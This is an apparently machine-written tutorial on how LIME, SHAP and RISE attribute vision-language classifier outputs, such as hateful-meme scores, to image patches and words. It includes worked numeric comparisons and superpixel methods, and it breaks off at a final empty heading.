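# LIME, SHAP and RISE for vision-language classifiers: what pixel and word attributions capture and what they miss about implicit cues

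## What vision-language classifiers do and what an attribution explains

A vision-language classifier is a machine-learning model that takes an image and a text together and outputs either a score for each of a fixed set of classes or a single score for how well the two match. One might take a chest X-ray with the radiologist's report and output a probability of COVID-19, while another might take a meme, a picture with a short text laid over it, and output a probability that it is hateful. LIME, SHAP and RISE explain a single output of such a model. They hide parts of the input, record how the output changes, and give each part a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. All three methods appeared between 2016 and 2018, a little before the best-known vision-language classifiers, and researchers have since applied them to these models.

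Memes are hard to classify because their meaning often depends on the image and text together. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the line "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. The line and the picture are each harmless, but together they are an insult. With roses instead of the skunk, the meme would be harmless again. The Facebook AI team used this example because they thought it distasteful to put real hate speech so prominently in a paper, and it does not appear in their dataset of 10,000 memes. The skunk meme is mean, but it isn't hate speech in the paper's sense, which requires an attack on people over a characteristic such as race, religion or disability. Hateful memes present a classifier with the same difficulty, because its output has to depend on the combination of image and text.

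### How two inputs become one score

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), a method for explaining a classifier's decisions in words, describes the general form of a vision-language classifier. A neural network called an encoder, *E*, turns the text *t* and the image *v* into a single list of numbers, the joint vector *c* = *E*(*t*, *v*). An output layer turns *c* into one raw score, or logit, per class, and the softmax function rescales the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The designer fixes the number of classes in advance. There are two for hateful memes, three for judging whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither, and 3,129 for one visual question-answering dataset, where each permitted answer is a separate class.

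*E* usually contains an image encoder, a text encoder and a step that combines their outputs. A major difference between models is where this step occurs.

CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, combines image and text only at the very end. Separate encoders turn the image and the text into vectors, and neither encoder receives the other's input. Linear projections then map the vectors into a shared space, where the score is their cosine similarity, which is high when they point in nearly the same direction. The team trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of *N* pairs, training raised the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lowered that of the *N*² − *N* false ones. Each batch had 32,768 pairs, so every step included more than a billion false pairings.

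CLIP is trained to match images with text, so it can classify an image when given the class names as text. The text encoder turns each name into a vector, and CLIP predicts the class whose vector is closest to the image's. With this method, CLIP equalled the accuracy of ResNet-50, an established image classifier, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on. To classify memes, researchers more often keep CLIP's encoders and train new layers on top of them.

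VisualBERT (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019), by contrast, combines the image and the text from the start. An object detector picks out regions of the image and represents each one as a vector. These vectors enter a Transformer together with the vectors for the words. A Transformer is a stack of layers, and in each layer self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mix of information from all the vectors. After one layer, the vector for "smell" can already carry information about the skunk.

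*LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) uses an arrangement somewhere in between, with nine layers for words alone and five for detected objects alone, followed by five cross-modality layers that pass information in both directions between words and objects. The final vector for a special token at the start of the sentence serves as the joint representation. Although LXMERT has separate lower layers, *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) classifies it as "early fusion" and CLIP as "late fusion", where fusion means combining the inputs.

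The effect of combining image and text late depends on the task. Li and colleagues built a version of VisualBERT that combined them only in one extra layer at the end. Accuracy fell from 70.80% to 68.18% on questions about photographs, and from 67.4% to 64.6% on NLVR², which tests whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. Accuracy was practically the same on matching phrases to regions of a picture (70.40% against 70.33%), so they suggested that a shallower model might be enough for that task.

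Memes show a larger gap, at least against the simplest form of late combination. Kiela and colleagues averaged the scores of a model that had only the picture and a model that had only the text. The average reached 63.2% accuracy, barely above the text model's 62.8%, on a test set where guessing gives 50%. A VisualBERT model with earlier training on captioned photographs reached 69.5%, and people reached 84.7%. In an average, the skunk contributes the same amount whatever line goes with it, so the pairing has no effect on the score. CLIP also combines late, but its cosine similarity multiplies the two vectors, so the effect of changing the picture depends on the words. "Late fusion" covers both designs, so a claim about late-fusion models may hold for only one of them.

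### Why the explanation comes from outside

Many current AI models that accept images are generative and answer in sentences, so a user can ask one why it gave its answer. A classifier of the kind described above outputs only probabilities, so a user cannot ask it for an explanation.

Developers still build such classifiers, and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues point to their use in today's production systems. In *TRACE*, Koushik, Treharne and colleagues (2026) built a hateful-meme classifier around CLIP-type encoders that reached 80.7% accuracy on the Hateful Memes dataset. In the same study, Google's generative model Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 74.1% when prompted without task-specific training. A generative system with 55 billion parameters had earlier scored 80.8%, while the encoders tried in *TRACE* have between roughly 0.4 and 1.1 billion. This comparison somewhat favors TRACE, which relies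 on larger generative models to caption the memes before classification. Newer generative models may also have overtaken it. Despite both caveats, a moderator still has to account for a decision that a classifier has already made.

A generative model that is given the classifier's input and verdict and asked for the reason is explaining a decision made by another model. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues warn that such explanations are often plausible, meaning reasonable to a human reader, without being faithful, meaning true to what the classifier used. For the skunk meme, the classifier might have reacted to the word "smell" and ignored the picture, and a generative model could still explain the joke very well without revealing this.

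Generative models may not do much better when they describe themselves. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) says in its subtitle that humans follow introspective rules and vision-language models don't. Methods that change the input and measure the effect on the output avoid this problem because they don't rely on a model's description of itself, but they have other problems.

### What a local attribution is

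An attribution is a number that an explanation method assigns to one part of an input to measure how much that part raised or lowered a particular output. It is *local* when it concerns a single prediction. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, contrast this with global explanation, which describes a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. A word that strongly affects predictions across thousands of memes may have little effect on the prediction for a particular meme, or vice versa.

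An attribution method is *black-box* if it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank call a method *white-box* if it needs access to the model's internals, such as gradients or attention weights. LIME, RISE and the general form of SHAP are black-box, so the same procedure works on CLIP, VisualBERT or a commercial system with secret internals, as long as the system returns a score.

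All three methods follow the same basic procedure. The analyst divides the input into units, the smallest parts that will receive an attribution. For the skunk meme, these might be sixteen patches of the picture and the six words of the line. The analyst then masks some units by replacing them with neutral content, such as black pixels for a patch or a placeholder for a word, and runs the classifier on the altered meme. After many runs with different units masked, the analyst has a record of which units were present in each run and what score the classifier gave. Each method then turns this record into one number per unit. LIME fits a simple linear model to the record, SHAP averages each unit's effect over the orders in which the units could be added, and RISE averages the scores from the runs in which the unit remained visible.

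Covert and colleagues found this pattern in 26 published methods. They describe each method by how it removes a part, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises each part's influence. They trace the logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which identifies what a factor does by comparing a case that has it with an otherwise identical case that lacks it.

The analyst also has to specify which output to explain, because the same picture yields different scores for different classes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) show a photograph of several sheep for which ResNet-50 gave some probability to "cow", and their RISE map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep. For a meme classifier, the output is normally the probability of "hateful", and for CLIP it is the similarity between the picture and a text.

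### Which parts mattered, and why they mean what they do

An attribution identifies which parts of a particular input moved the classifier's output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, examines a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages outside its training data. LIME's scores for one message showed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem, but readers could recognize it once they saw which words the classifier had used.

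The example works well because the fault lay in the words themselves. A header word should not affect a judgement about religion, so pointing at it is enough to show the problem. The sheep example is less clear. The map locates the evidence for "cow" on the black animal, but it does not show why that animal counted as evidence for "cow". Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have held few black sheep. That is a sensible guess, but checking it would require looking at the training images.

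The gap is wider when classes differ only in fine details. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), maps for a classifier of bird species tend to highlight the head or upper body whatever the species. Because the maps are almost identical, an observer can only speculate whether the colour, texture or shape of a body part determined the prediction. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes a method that scores named concepts as well as locations, and gives the example of an ox that a network labelled "dalmatian". The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the raw score for that label. An ordinary map could have highlighted the ox's hide, but viewers would have had to guess which property of the hide mattered, and might not have chosen "spotted".

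Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that masking patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole picture. This is a limit of the format as well as of any one method. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, gives the general form of these explanations as a sum with one term for each unit, so everything they report must be an amount assigned to some patch or word.

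Suppose a classifier gives the skunk meme a high score for unkindness, and the attributions are as good as they could be, with the largest values on the animal and the word "smell". These values rule out, for instance, that the classifier responded to the grass in the background. But a reader who had never heard of skunks could not learn from them why the meme is unkind. The insult depends on knowing that skunks stink and seeing that the praise is therefore ironic, and neither is written or drawn in the meme. The same attributions could come from a classifier that has picked up the irony or from one that has only learned that animals next to remarks about the body tend to go with insults.

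An implicit cue is something that a correct reading of an input depends on but that is not expressed by any single region or word. Examples include irony, cultural references and the circumstances of a post. Koushik and colleagues designed TRACE to address such cues. They argue that a system needs cultural context to understand a meme and that the meme's text may not supply it, so they use a generative model to write captions that make cultural references explicit before classification. In the original meme, no pixels or words correspond to this context, so an attribution method cannot mask it.

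## How LIME, SHAP and RISE turn masked inputs into scores

LIME, SHAP and RISE differ in which masked inputs they run through the classifier and in how they calculate attribution scores from the results. As a simple example, suppose that the skunk meme has only two units, the whole picture and the whole line of text, and that a classifier rates it for unkindness. With invented numbers, the output is 0.9 for the complete meme and 0.1 for the picture alone, the text alone and a blank input. This classifier responds only to the combination of picture and text, as a correct reading of the meme requires.

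Two units, the picture and the text, allow only four possible inputs, so an analyst can run them all without random sampling. The scores still differ between methods. SHAP gives each unit 0.4, RISE gives each 0.5, and LIME gives each between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on one setting.

### LIME: a weighted linear fit

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues describe each altered input by a list *z* of ones and zeros, with a one for every unit that is present and a zero for every unit that the analyst has masked. The original input is a list of ones. The algorithm then runs as follows:

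1. Draw *N* random lists and build the altered input that belongs to each.
2. Run the classifier on every altered input and record the output *f*(*z*), normally the probability of one class.
3. Give each altered input a weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Find the linear model *g*(*z*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*z*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*z*ₙ that makes the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(*z*)[*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]², as small as possible with at most *K* units in it.

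The linear model is the surrogate, and its coefficients *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are the scores. LIME limits the explanation to *K* units because nobody can take in hundreds of scores. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the *K* units with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit their coefficients by least squares. For their image examples, they set *K* to 10.

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes some differences between LIME's released software and the original paper. The software's final fit is a ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients slightly. The software measures distance on the lists of ones and zeros. If a share *q* of the units is present, the distance is 1 − √*q* and the weight is exp(−(1 − √*q*)²/2ν²), with a default kernel width ν of 0.25. For the skunk meme, cut into sixteen patches and six words,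 an input gets a weight of 0.996 with one of the 22 units masked, 0.50 with half of them masked, and 0.007 with only one left.

The software also draws its samples differently for images and for text. For an image, it removes each superpixel independently with probability 0.5, so most samples lack about half of the picture. For text, it first picks how many words to remove, with every number equally likely, and then picks the words (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). Lightly altered sentences are therefore as common among the samples as heavily altered ones. When it removes a word, it removes every occurrence of that word.

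On the two-unit meme, the result depends on the weights. With equal weights for all four inputs, the best linear model is

*g* = −0.1 + 0.4 × picture + 0.4 × text.

The linear surrogate predicts 0.7 for the complete meme, where the classifier gives 0.9, and −0.1 for the blank input, where the classifier gives 0.1. For the picture alone or the text alone it predicts 0.3, where the classifier gives 0.1. Every prediction is off by 0.2, and no other linear model has a smaller squared error. A linear model adds separate effects for the picture and the text, so it cannot match a score that rises only when both are present. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a linear surrogate may be unfaithful when the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the original input, and they suggest reporting the error of the fit along with the scores.

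A narrower kernel changes the scores. The blank input is the furthest from the original, so its weight shrinks fastest. Once that weight is negligible, the surrogate can pass through the other three points exactly:

*g* = −0.7 + 0.8 × picture + 0.8 × text.

Each coefficient is now 0.8, the amount by which the output falls when that unit alone is masked, but the linear model then predicts −0.7 for the blank input. Covert and colleagues prove that, in general, LIME's coefficients equal the effects of removing each unit on its own if only the original and the inputs with one unit masked carry weight. The default width of 0.25 is already narrow enough in the two-unit case, where the blank input gets a weight of about 0.0003 and both coefficients come out at 0.80 without the ridge penalty.

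The same default width gives a different result on a meme with more units. Suppose the meme has 22 units and the output rises from 0.1 to 0.9 only when two particular units are both present. With coin-toss sampling and the default width, LIME gives these two units about 0.43 each. Most samples lack about half the units, so few are close to the original and the fit reflects the heavily masked ones. Removing either of the two units from the full meme would lower the output by 0.8. An analyst who reads a LIME score as the size of that drop would therefore underestimate it by almost half, although the same reading is correct for the meme with two units.

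### What LIME converges to

LIME's scores vary slightly between runs because its samples are random. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that, for both versions of the software, the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of samples grows, provided the classifier's output is bounded. They give an explicit formula for these values in terms of the classifier, the input and the kernel width. Their analysis leaves out the optional step that selects *K* units.

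Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee for images is weak in practice because the number of samples it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and includes a factor of e^(4/ν²), about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width. But this is a worst-case bound. When they ran LIME on a simple test classifier with the usual 1,000 samples, the scores were close to the theoretical values.

The formula becomes readable when the kernel is very wide, so that all samples count equally. The image version then gives unit *j* the score

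*b*ⱼ = 2 × (average output when *j* is present − average output over all samples).

On the two-unit meme, the average output with the picture present is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, and the overall average is 0.3. Twice the difference is 0.4, as before.

Garreau and Mardaoui checked whether such scores make sense on classifiers simple enough for the right answer to be obvious. One, a shape detector, outputs 1 if certain pixels are bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel scores 1 and every other superpixel scores 0. If the shape extends over *p* superpixels, each of them scores roughly 1/2^(*p*−1), so two superpixels get a half each and three get a quarter each. The score halves even when only a sliver of the shape crosses into a second superpixel. LIME's scores therefore depend on where the superpixel boundaries fall (see the next section).

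A shape detector is a simplified version of a meme classifier that needs several parts of its input at once. In theory, the units that matter receive positive scores and the others receive none. But the individual scores shrink quickly as the number of necessary units grows. If a prediction depended on five units together, each would score about a sixteenth of the total effect, and a user could easily mistake these necessary units for unimportant ones.

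A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. For such a classifier, LIME's score for a superpixel equals the sum over its pixels of the coefficient times the difference between the pixel's value and its replacement. The kernel width doesn't affect this score. A superpixel that looks the same as its replacement scores zero, however large its coefficients are.

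Real networks are not linear, but some are approximately linear between the original image and the fully masked one. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this by comparing LIME with integrated gradients, a white-box method that adds up a network's gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input. They measured overlap as the number of superpixels in both methods' top five divided by the number in either. Over 1,000 images, overlap averaged 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a 159-layer image classifier, compared with about 0.05 for randomly chosen superpixels. Overlap fell as the networks became more complex, so the linear case is at best a rough guide to what LIME computes for a large vision-language classifier.

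The text results are similar. Mardaoui and Garreau studied a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Over 100 runs on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave these three words large positive scores, with the largest for "food", and gave the rest scores near zero. In another example, though, the score for "came" was negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and they find the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

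*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) sorts the many variants of LIME by the part of the algorithm they change and the problem they address. A score labeled only "LIME" may therefore come from a procedure that uses different sampling, weights or surrogate from the original.

### SHAP: an average over orders

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes its formula from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payout among players. In SHAP, the players are the units and the payout is the classifier's output. One starts from the fully masked input and reveals the units one at a time in some order, crediting each unit with the change in output when it appears. A unit's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

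The meme's two units, the picture and the text, can be added in two orders. If the picture is added first, the output stays at 0.1, and adding the text then raises it to 0.9, so the picture gets a credit of 0 and the text gets 0.8. In the other order the credits swap, so each unit's average credit is 0.4.

With more units, many orders lead to the same comparison, so the formula counts them together:

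φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every set *S* of units that excludes unit *i*. Here |*S*| is the number of units in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only those units are present. The second bracket is the change in output when unit *i* joins the set. The first bracket weights that change by the share of orders in which exactly the units in *S* come before *i*. The units in *S* can be ordered in |*S*|! ways and the units after *i* in (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ways, out of *n*! orders of all the units. With two units, both weights are 1/2. With 22 units, the effect of adding "smell" to a blank meme has a weight of 1/22. Its effect on one particular set of eleven other units has a weight of less than one in seven million, but there are 352,716 such sets, and their weights also add up to 1/22.

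Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the model's expected output given only the units in *S*, averaged over everything the missing units might have contained. This average can rarely be computed for an image. If the units are independent and the model is linear, it equals the output of a single run with the missing units set to their mean values. Practical versions for images and text simplify further by replacing the missing units with black pixels or a placeholder token. The independence and linearity assumptions do not hold for a classifier that processes skunks and compliments together, and the choice of replacement can change the scores considerably.

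Shapley values have four properties that together single them out from every other way of dividing the output:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the difference between the output for the complete input and the output for the fully masked one. In the example, 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.9 − 0.1.
- **Symmetry.** Two units that make the same difference to every set of other units get the same score.
- **Dummy.** A unit that never changes the output gets zero.
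- **Additivity.** If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each unit's score is the sum of its scores for those two models.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from three properties. Local accuracy corresponds to efficiency, and missingness means that a unit absent from the original input gets no score. Consistency means that a unit's score must not fall if the model changes so that the unit's contribution rises or stays the same, whatever else is present. The uniqueness result is an advantage over LIME, whose weights are a matter of judgement. But the theorem takes *v* as given and doesn't specify how to mask a unit, and it is persuasive only to people who already want the scores to add up.

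The obstacle to using the formula directly is its cost. The 22-unit meme has 2²², or about 4.2 million, possible inputs. Lundberg and Lee's best-known shortcut, KernelSHAP, relies on a connection with LIME. They prove that LIME's regression yields exact Shapley values if one removes the limit on the number of units and replaces the distance-based weights with

π(*z*) = (*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*)],

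where *k* is the number of units present and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* units from *n*. When every unit or no unit is present, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to match the classifier exactly on those two inputs. This is what makes the scores add up. In the two-unit case the surrogate must give 0.1 for the blank input and 0.9 for the complete meme. The two remaining inputs have equal weights, so the best fit divides the difference of 0.8 equally. The surrogate then predicts 0.5 for the picture alone, where the classifier gives 0.1.

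LIME gives high weight only to inputs close to the original, while KernelSHAP gives high weight to both nearly complete and nearly blank inputs and very low weight to those in between. With 22 units, KernelSHAP gives a weight of about 0.045 to an input with a single unit present or a single unit masked, and about 0.00000025 to one with half the units present. KernelSHAP is therefore less local than LIME, in that a nearly blank meme influences the result as much as a nearly complete one.

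In practice, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of the possible inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the scores match Shapley values exactly only when the regression covers all possible inputs, and that a sampled version has its own errors. Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with direct sampling of the Shapley formula on two decision trees, with 10 and 100 inputs, repeating each estimate 200 times. KernelSHAP came closer to the true values with fewer runs of the model. LIME's scores on the same trees could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

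### RISE: an average over random masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) fits no surrogate. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the average output of the classifier over all random masks that leave the pixel visible. The idea is that the output tends to be high when a mask preserves the pixels that matter. They estimate this average from *N* masks *M*₁ to *M*_N:

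*S*(λ) = [1/(*N* · E[*M*])] × Σ *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*ᵢ) · *M*ᵢ(λ).

Here λ is a pixel, *I* is the image, and *M*ᵢ(λ) is the mask's value at that pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for fully visible. ⊙ means multiplying the image by the mask pixel by pixel. E[*M*] is the average mask value, one half in the RISE experiments. To produce the map, RISE weights each mask by the output it produced, adds up the weighted masks, and divides the sum by the number of masks in which a pixel is expected to be visible.

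RISE masks coarse regions instead of individual pixels because small scattered changes can shift a network's output erratically, and because a 224 × 224 image has 2^50,176 possible pixel masks, far too many to sample well. The method starts from a 7 × 7 grid and switches each cell on with probability 0.5. It enlarges the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which turns the hard edges between cells into gradual transitions, and then cuts out a 224 × 224 window at a random position. The cell boundaries therefore fall in different places from mask to mask, so the final map is smooth and doesn't depend on any fixed division of the image. Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks for ResNet-50 and 4,000 for VGG16, another image classifier.

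For the two-unit meme, the classifier outputs 0.9 when the picture and text are both visible and 0.1 when only the picture is. The picture's score is the average of the two, 0.5. The text gets 0.5 for the same reason.

RISE does not give a score of 0 to regions that have no effect. Suppose the meme also had a plain border that never affected the output. SHAP would give the border 0, and so would LIME with equal weights. RISE would give it 0.3, the average output over all the masks, because the skunk and the text are both still present in a quarter of the masks that show the border. RISE scores are therefore meaningful only relative to other scores in the same map. A heat map hides this offset because its color scale normally runs from the lowest score to the highest.

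Dividing by the expected number of masks that leave a pixel visible also adds some noise. If a border pixel happens to be visible in slightly more than half of the masks, its score comes out slightly too high. Petsiuk and colleagues report that sampling sometimes makes their maps noisy, especially for objects of varying sizes.

### Why the same record gives different numbers

With only two units, every method can use the complete record, so the differences in the table arise because each method computes a different quantity, not because of sampling error.

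| Method | Picture | Text | Sum | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | average change when the unit appears, over all orders |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | average output with the unit minus average output without it |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | fall in output when the unit alone disappears |
| RISE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | average output with the unit present |

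The first two rows agree only because there are two units. LIME with equal weights computes the Banzhaf value from game theory, as Covert and colleagues show. Both this and the Shapley value average the effect of adding a unit to sets of other units. The Banzhaf value gives every set equal weight, while the Shapley value gives every set size equal total weight. These weightings match when there is only one other unit but differ when there are more. Suppose the output is 0.9 if the skunk, the word "smell" and the rest of the sentence are all present, and 0.1 otherwise. SHAP gives each of the three 0.27, which adds up to the full 0.8. LIME with equal weights gives each 0.2, for a total of 0.6, and with a very narrow kernel it gives each 0.8, for a total of 2.4.

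RISE scores a unit by the average output when the unit is present, while LIME with equal weights also subtracts the average output when it is absent. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula implies that, if both methods use the same units, baseline and on/off masks, this LIME score is twice the difference between the RISE score and the overall average. In the example, the RISE score is 0.5 and the overall average is 0.3, so the LIME score is 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4. Under these conditions, the two methods rank the units in the same order. The maps users see differ mainly because RISE uses soft, shifting masks, while LIME uses fixed superpixels and weights.

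Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement between two methods is evidence about the classifier only if the methods use the same baselines and perturb the input in the same way. The two-unit meme supports this conclusion, since its classifier is fully known and the methods still give different scores. Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value because it takes account of all the combinations and divides the output completely. That is a good reason to use it for dividing up the output, for example to work out how much came from the text. A moderator might instead want to know whether the meme would have passed without its text. The narrow-kernel score of 0.8 measures the effect of removing the text directly, whereas a moderator could wrongly infer from the SHAP score of 0.4 that removing it would only halve the effect.

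No single number in the table shows that the picture and the text affect the output only together. SHAP would also give 0.4 to each for a classifier in which each raised the output by 0.4 on its own, so distinguishing the two classifiers requires a separate measure of interaction.

### Scoring a picture and its words together

Ribeiro and colleagues present LIME for text and for images separately, but the algorithm allows a list *z* to contain both. An analyst can put the sixteen patches and six words of the skunk meme into one list of 22 entries, mask patches and words in the same samples, and fit one surrogate to all of them. If the analyst instead explained the picture with the text always present, and then the text with the picture always present, both would score 0.8 on the two-unit meme, and these scores would not be comparable with those from a joint explanation.

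The joint version raises choices that the separate versions do not. One is how to sample, since the software uses coin tosses for superpixels and a uniformly chosen number of deletions for words. Another is how finely to divide the picture and the text, since LIME's weights depend only on how many units are present. The meme has sixteen patches and six words, so masking all the words gives a weight of 0.84, while masking all the patches gives 0.16. LIME thus treats the picture alone as much closer to the original than the text alone, only because the picture was divided into more units. Coin tosses add to the imbalance because they mask all six words in one sample out of 64, but all sixteen patches in only one out of 65,536. A run of 1,000 samples will almost certainly not include the text without any of the picture.

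SHAP is the easiest method to apply to images and text together, because its formula works for any collection of units. Parcalabescu and Frank have used it on CLIP, LXMERT and the ALBEF family of models. They treat patches and words alike when forming subsets, and replace masked patches with zeros and masked words with a [MASK] token. They also adjust patch size to text length so that the image and text have similar numbers of units, which gives sixteen patches for most of their examples. Because Shapley values add up to the change in output, patch and word scores are on the same scale, and an analyst can sum them over a whole image or sentence.

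RISE needs the most adaptation. Petsiuk and colleagues designed it for images, and they masked only the image even in their one experiment involving language. They took a captioning model, which predicts the next word from an image and the words so far, and computed a map for each word of the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street." The map for "horse" shows which parts of the image raised the probability of that word. The words stay fixed and receive no scores. The same procedure applied to a meme classifier would show which parts of the picture matter given the text, but would not measure the text's contribution.

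RISE's formula could also be applied to words. An analyst could add one random entry per word to each mask, replace the word with a placeholder when its entry is zero, and average the outputs over the masks in which the word remained. Some of what makes RISE work on images would be lost, because a mask can partly dim a pixel or shift by a few pixels, while a word can only be present or missing. The scores also have no meaningful total, so one cannot compare a picture with a sentence by summing over 50,176 pixels and six words.

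### Runs, chance and negative scores

Nearly all the computing time goes into running the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples per explanation for text, and the LIME software defaults to 5,000 for text and 1,000 for images. RISE used 4,000 or 8,000 masks. Each additional unit doubles the number of runs needed for exact Shapley values, so analysts have to sample. Parcalabescu and Frank run 2*n* + 1 randomly chosen sets for *n* units, which for the 22-unit meme means 45 out of 4.2 million. This is few enough to explain thousands of examples and average the results, which was their purpose, but it gives little reason to trust the score of one particular word. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took Ribeiro and colleagues about ten minutes on a laptop. The runs are independent, so modern hardware can process many at once.

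The scores depend partly on chance because LIME and KernelSHAP draw random sets of units, while RISE draws random grids and shifts. Limiting LIME to *K* units can amplify this variation, since a small change in the samples may decide which of two similar units is included. SHAP scores also vary if the analyst fills in masked units with random examples from a dataset instead of a fixed baseline. Fixing the random seed makes a result repeatable but no more accurate. Only more model runs reduce the random sampling error, which falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many.

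In LIME and SHAP, a negative score means that the unit lowered the output. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts flu, where "sneeze" and "headache" have positive scores and "no fatigue" has a negative one. In a two-class classifier, a unit that lowers the probability of "hateful" raises the probability of "not hateful" by the same amount, so its scores for the two classes differ only in sign. LIME's image explanations usually highlight only the superpixels with the highest positive scores, so users may never see the negative ones.

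However, a score's sign depends on the comparison behind it. Lundberg and Lee describe a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the first symptom to appear adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so SHAP gives each symptom +1. LIME with a very narrow kernel gives each symptom −3, because removing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5. When Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit, the most common answer agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME, which is evidence of SHAP's plausibility. But both sets of scores describe the model correctly, and a doctor who wanted to know the effect of curing the cough would need the −3.

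RISE scores cannot be negative when the model outputs a probability, because an average of probabilities cannot fall below zero. A pixel that lowers the class's probability gets a score below the average over all the masks, and readers who don't know that average can't tell it from a pixel that has no effect. In the sickness example, both symptoms score 3.5, above the overall average of 3. CLIP's similarity score can be negative, so RISE scores computed from it can be too. But a negative score means only that the image and the text matched poorly in the runs where the pixel was visible, and the pixel may still have improved the match.

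## How images and text are divided and masked

How an analyst divides a meme into units, and what replaces a masked unit, can change the scores considerably even when the classifier and method stay the same.

### How superpixels are made

LIME's image software forms superpixels with the Quickshift algorithm by default, and SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) is a common alternative. Both algorithms group pixels that are close in position and colour, without using any information about what the picture shows.

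Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, describe SLIC as a local version of k-means, a standard clustering method. The user sets the number of superpixels, *k*. For a picture with *N* pixels, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Place *k* cluster centres on a regular grid, *S* = √(*N*/*k*) pixels apart. Move each one to the point in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood where the colour changes least, so that no centre starts on an edge.
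2. Assign each pixel to the nearest centre, comparing each centre only with the pixels in a 2*S* × 2*S* window around it.
3. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually ten times, and then attach any stray fragments to a neighbouring superpixel.

The distance in step 2 is *D* = √(*d*c² + (*d*s/*S*)²*m*²), where *d*c is the difference in colour and *d*s is the distance in pixels. The setting *m* controls compactness. A large *m* gives even, rounded superpixels, while a small *m* gives irregular ones that follow edges more closely. With *k* = 16 and a 224 × 224 picture, the centres start 56 pixels apart in a 4 × 4 grid, and the boundaries then bend towards changes of colour.

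Quickshift has no setting for the number of superpixels, so two memes segmented with the same settings can end up with very different numbers of units. As Vedaldi and Soatto explain in *Quick Shift and Kernel Methods for Mode Seeking*, the algorithm first estimates how densely other pixels surround each pixel in position and colour. It then links each pixel to the nearest one with a higher density. The links join all the pixels into a single tree, and cutting every link longer than a threshold breaks the tree into superpixels. A lower threshold produces more and smaller superpixels. In the image-processing library VLFeat, the user also sets the size of the neighbourhood for the density estimate.

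A skunk is black with a white stripe, so either algorithm could separate the stripe from the black fur and merge some of that fur with a dark shadow. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which lets people select regions by hand, lists such mergers among LIME's weaknesses. It adds that LIME is sensitive to slight image noise because the software chooses the superpixels automatically.

### Why the division changes the question

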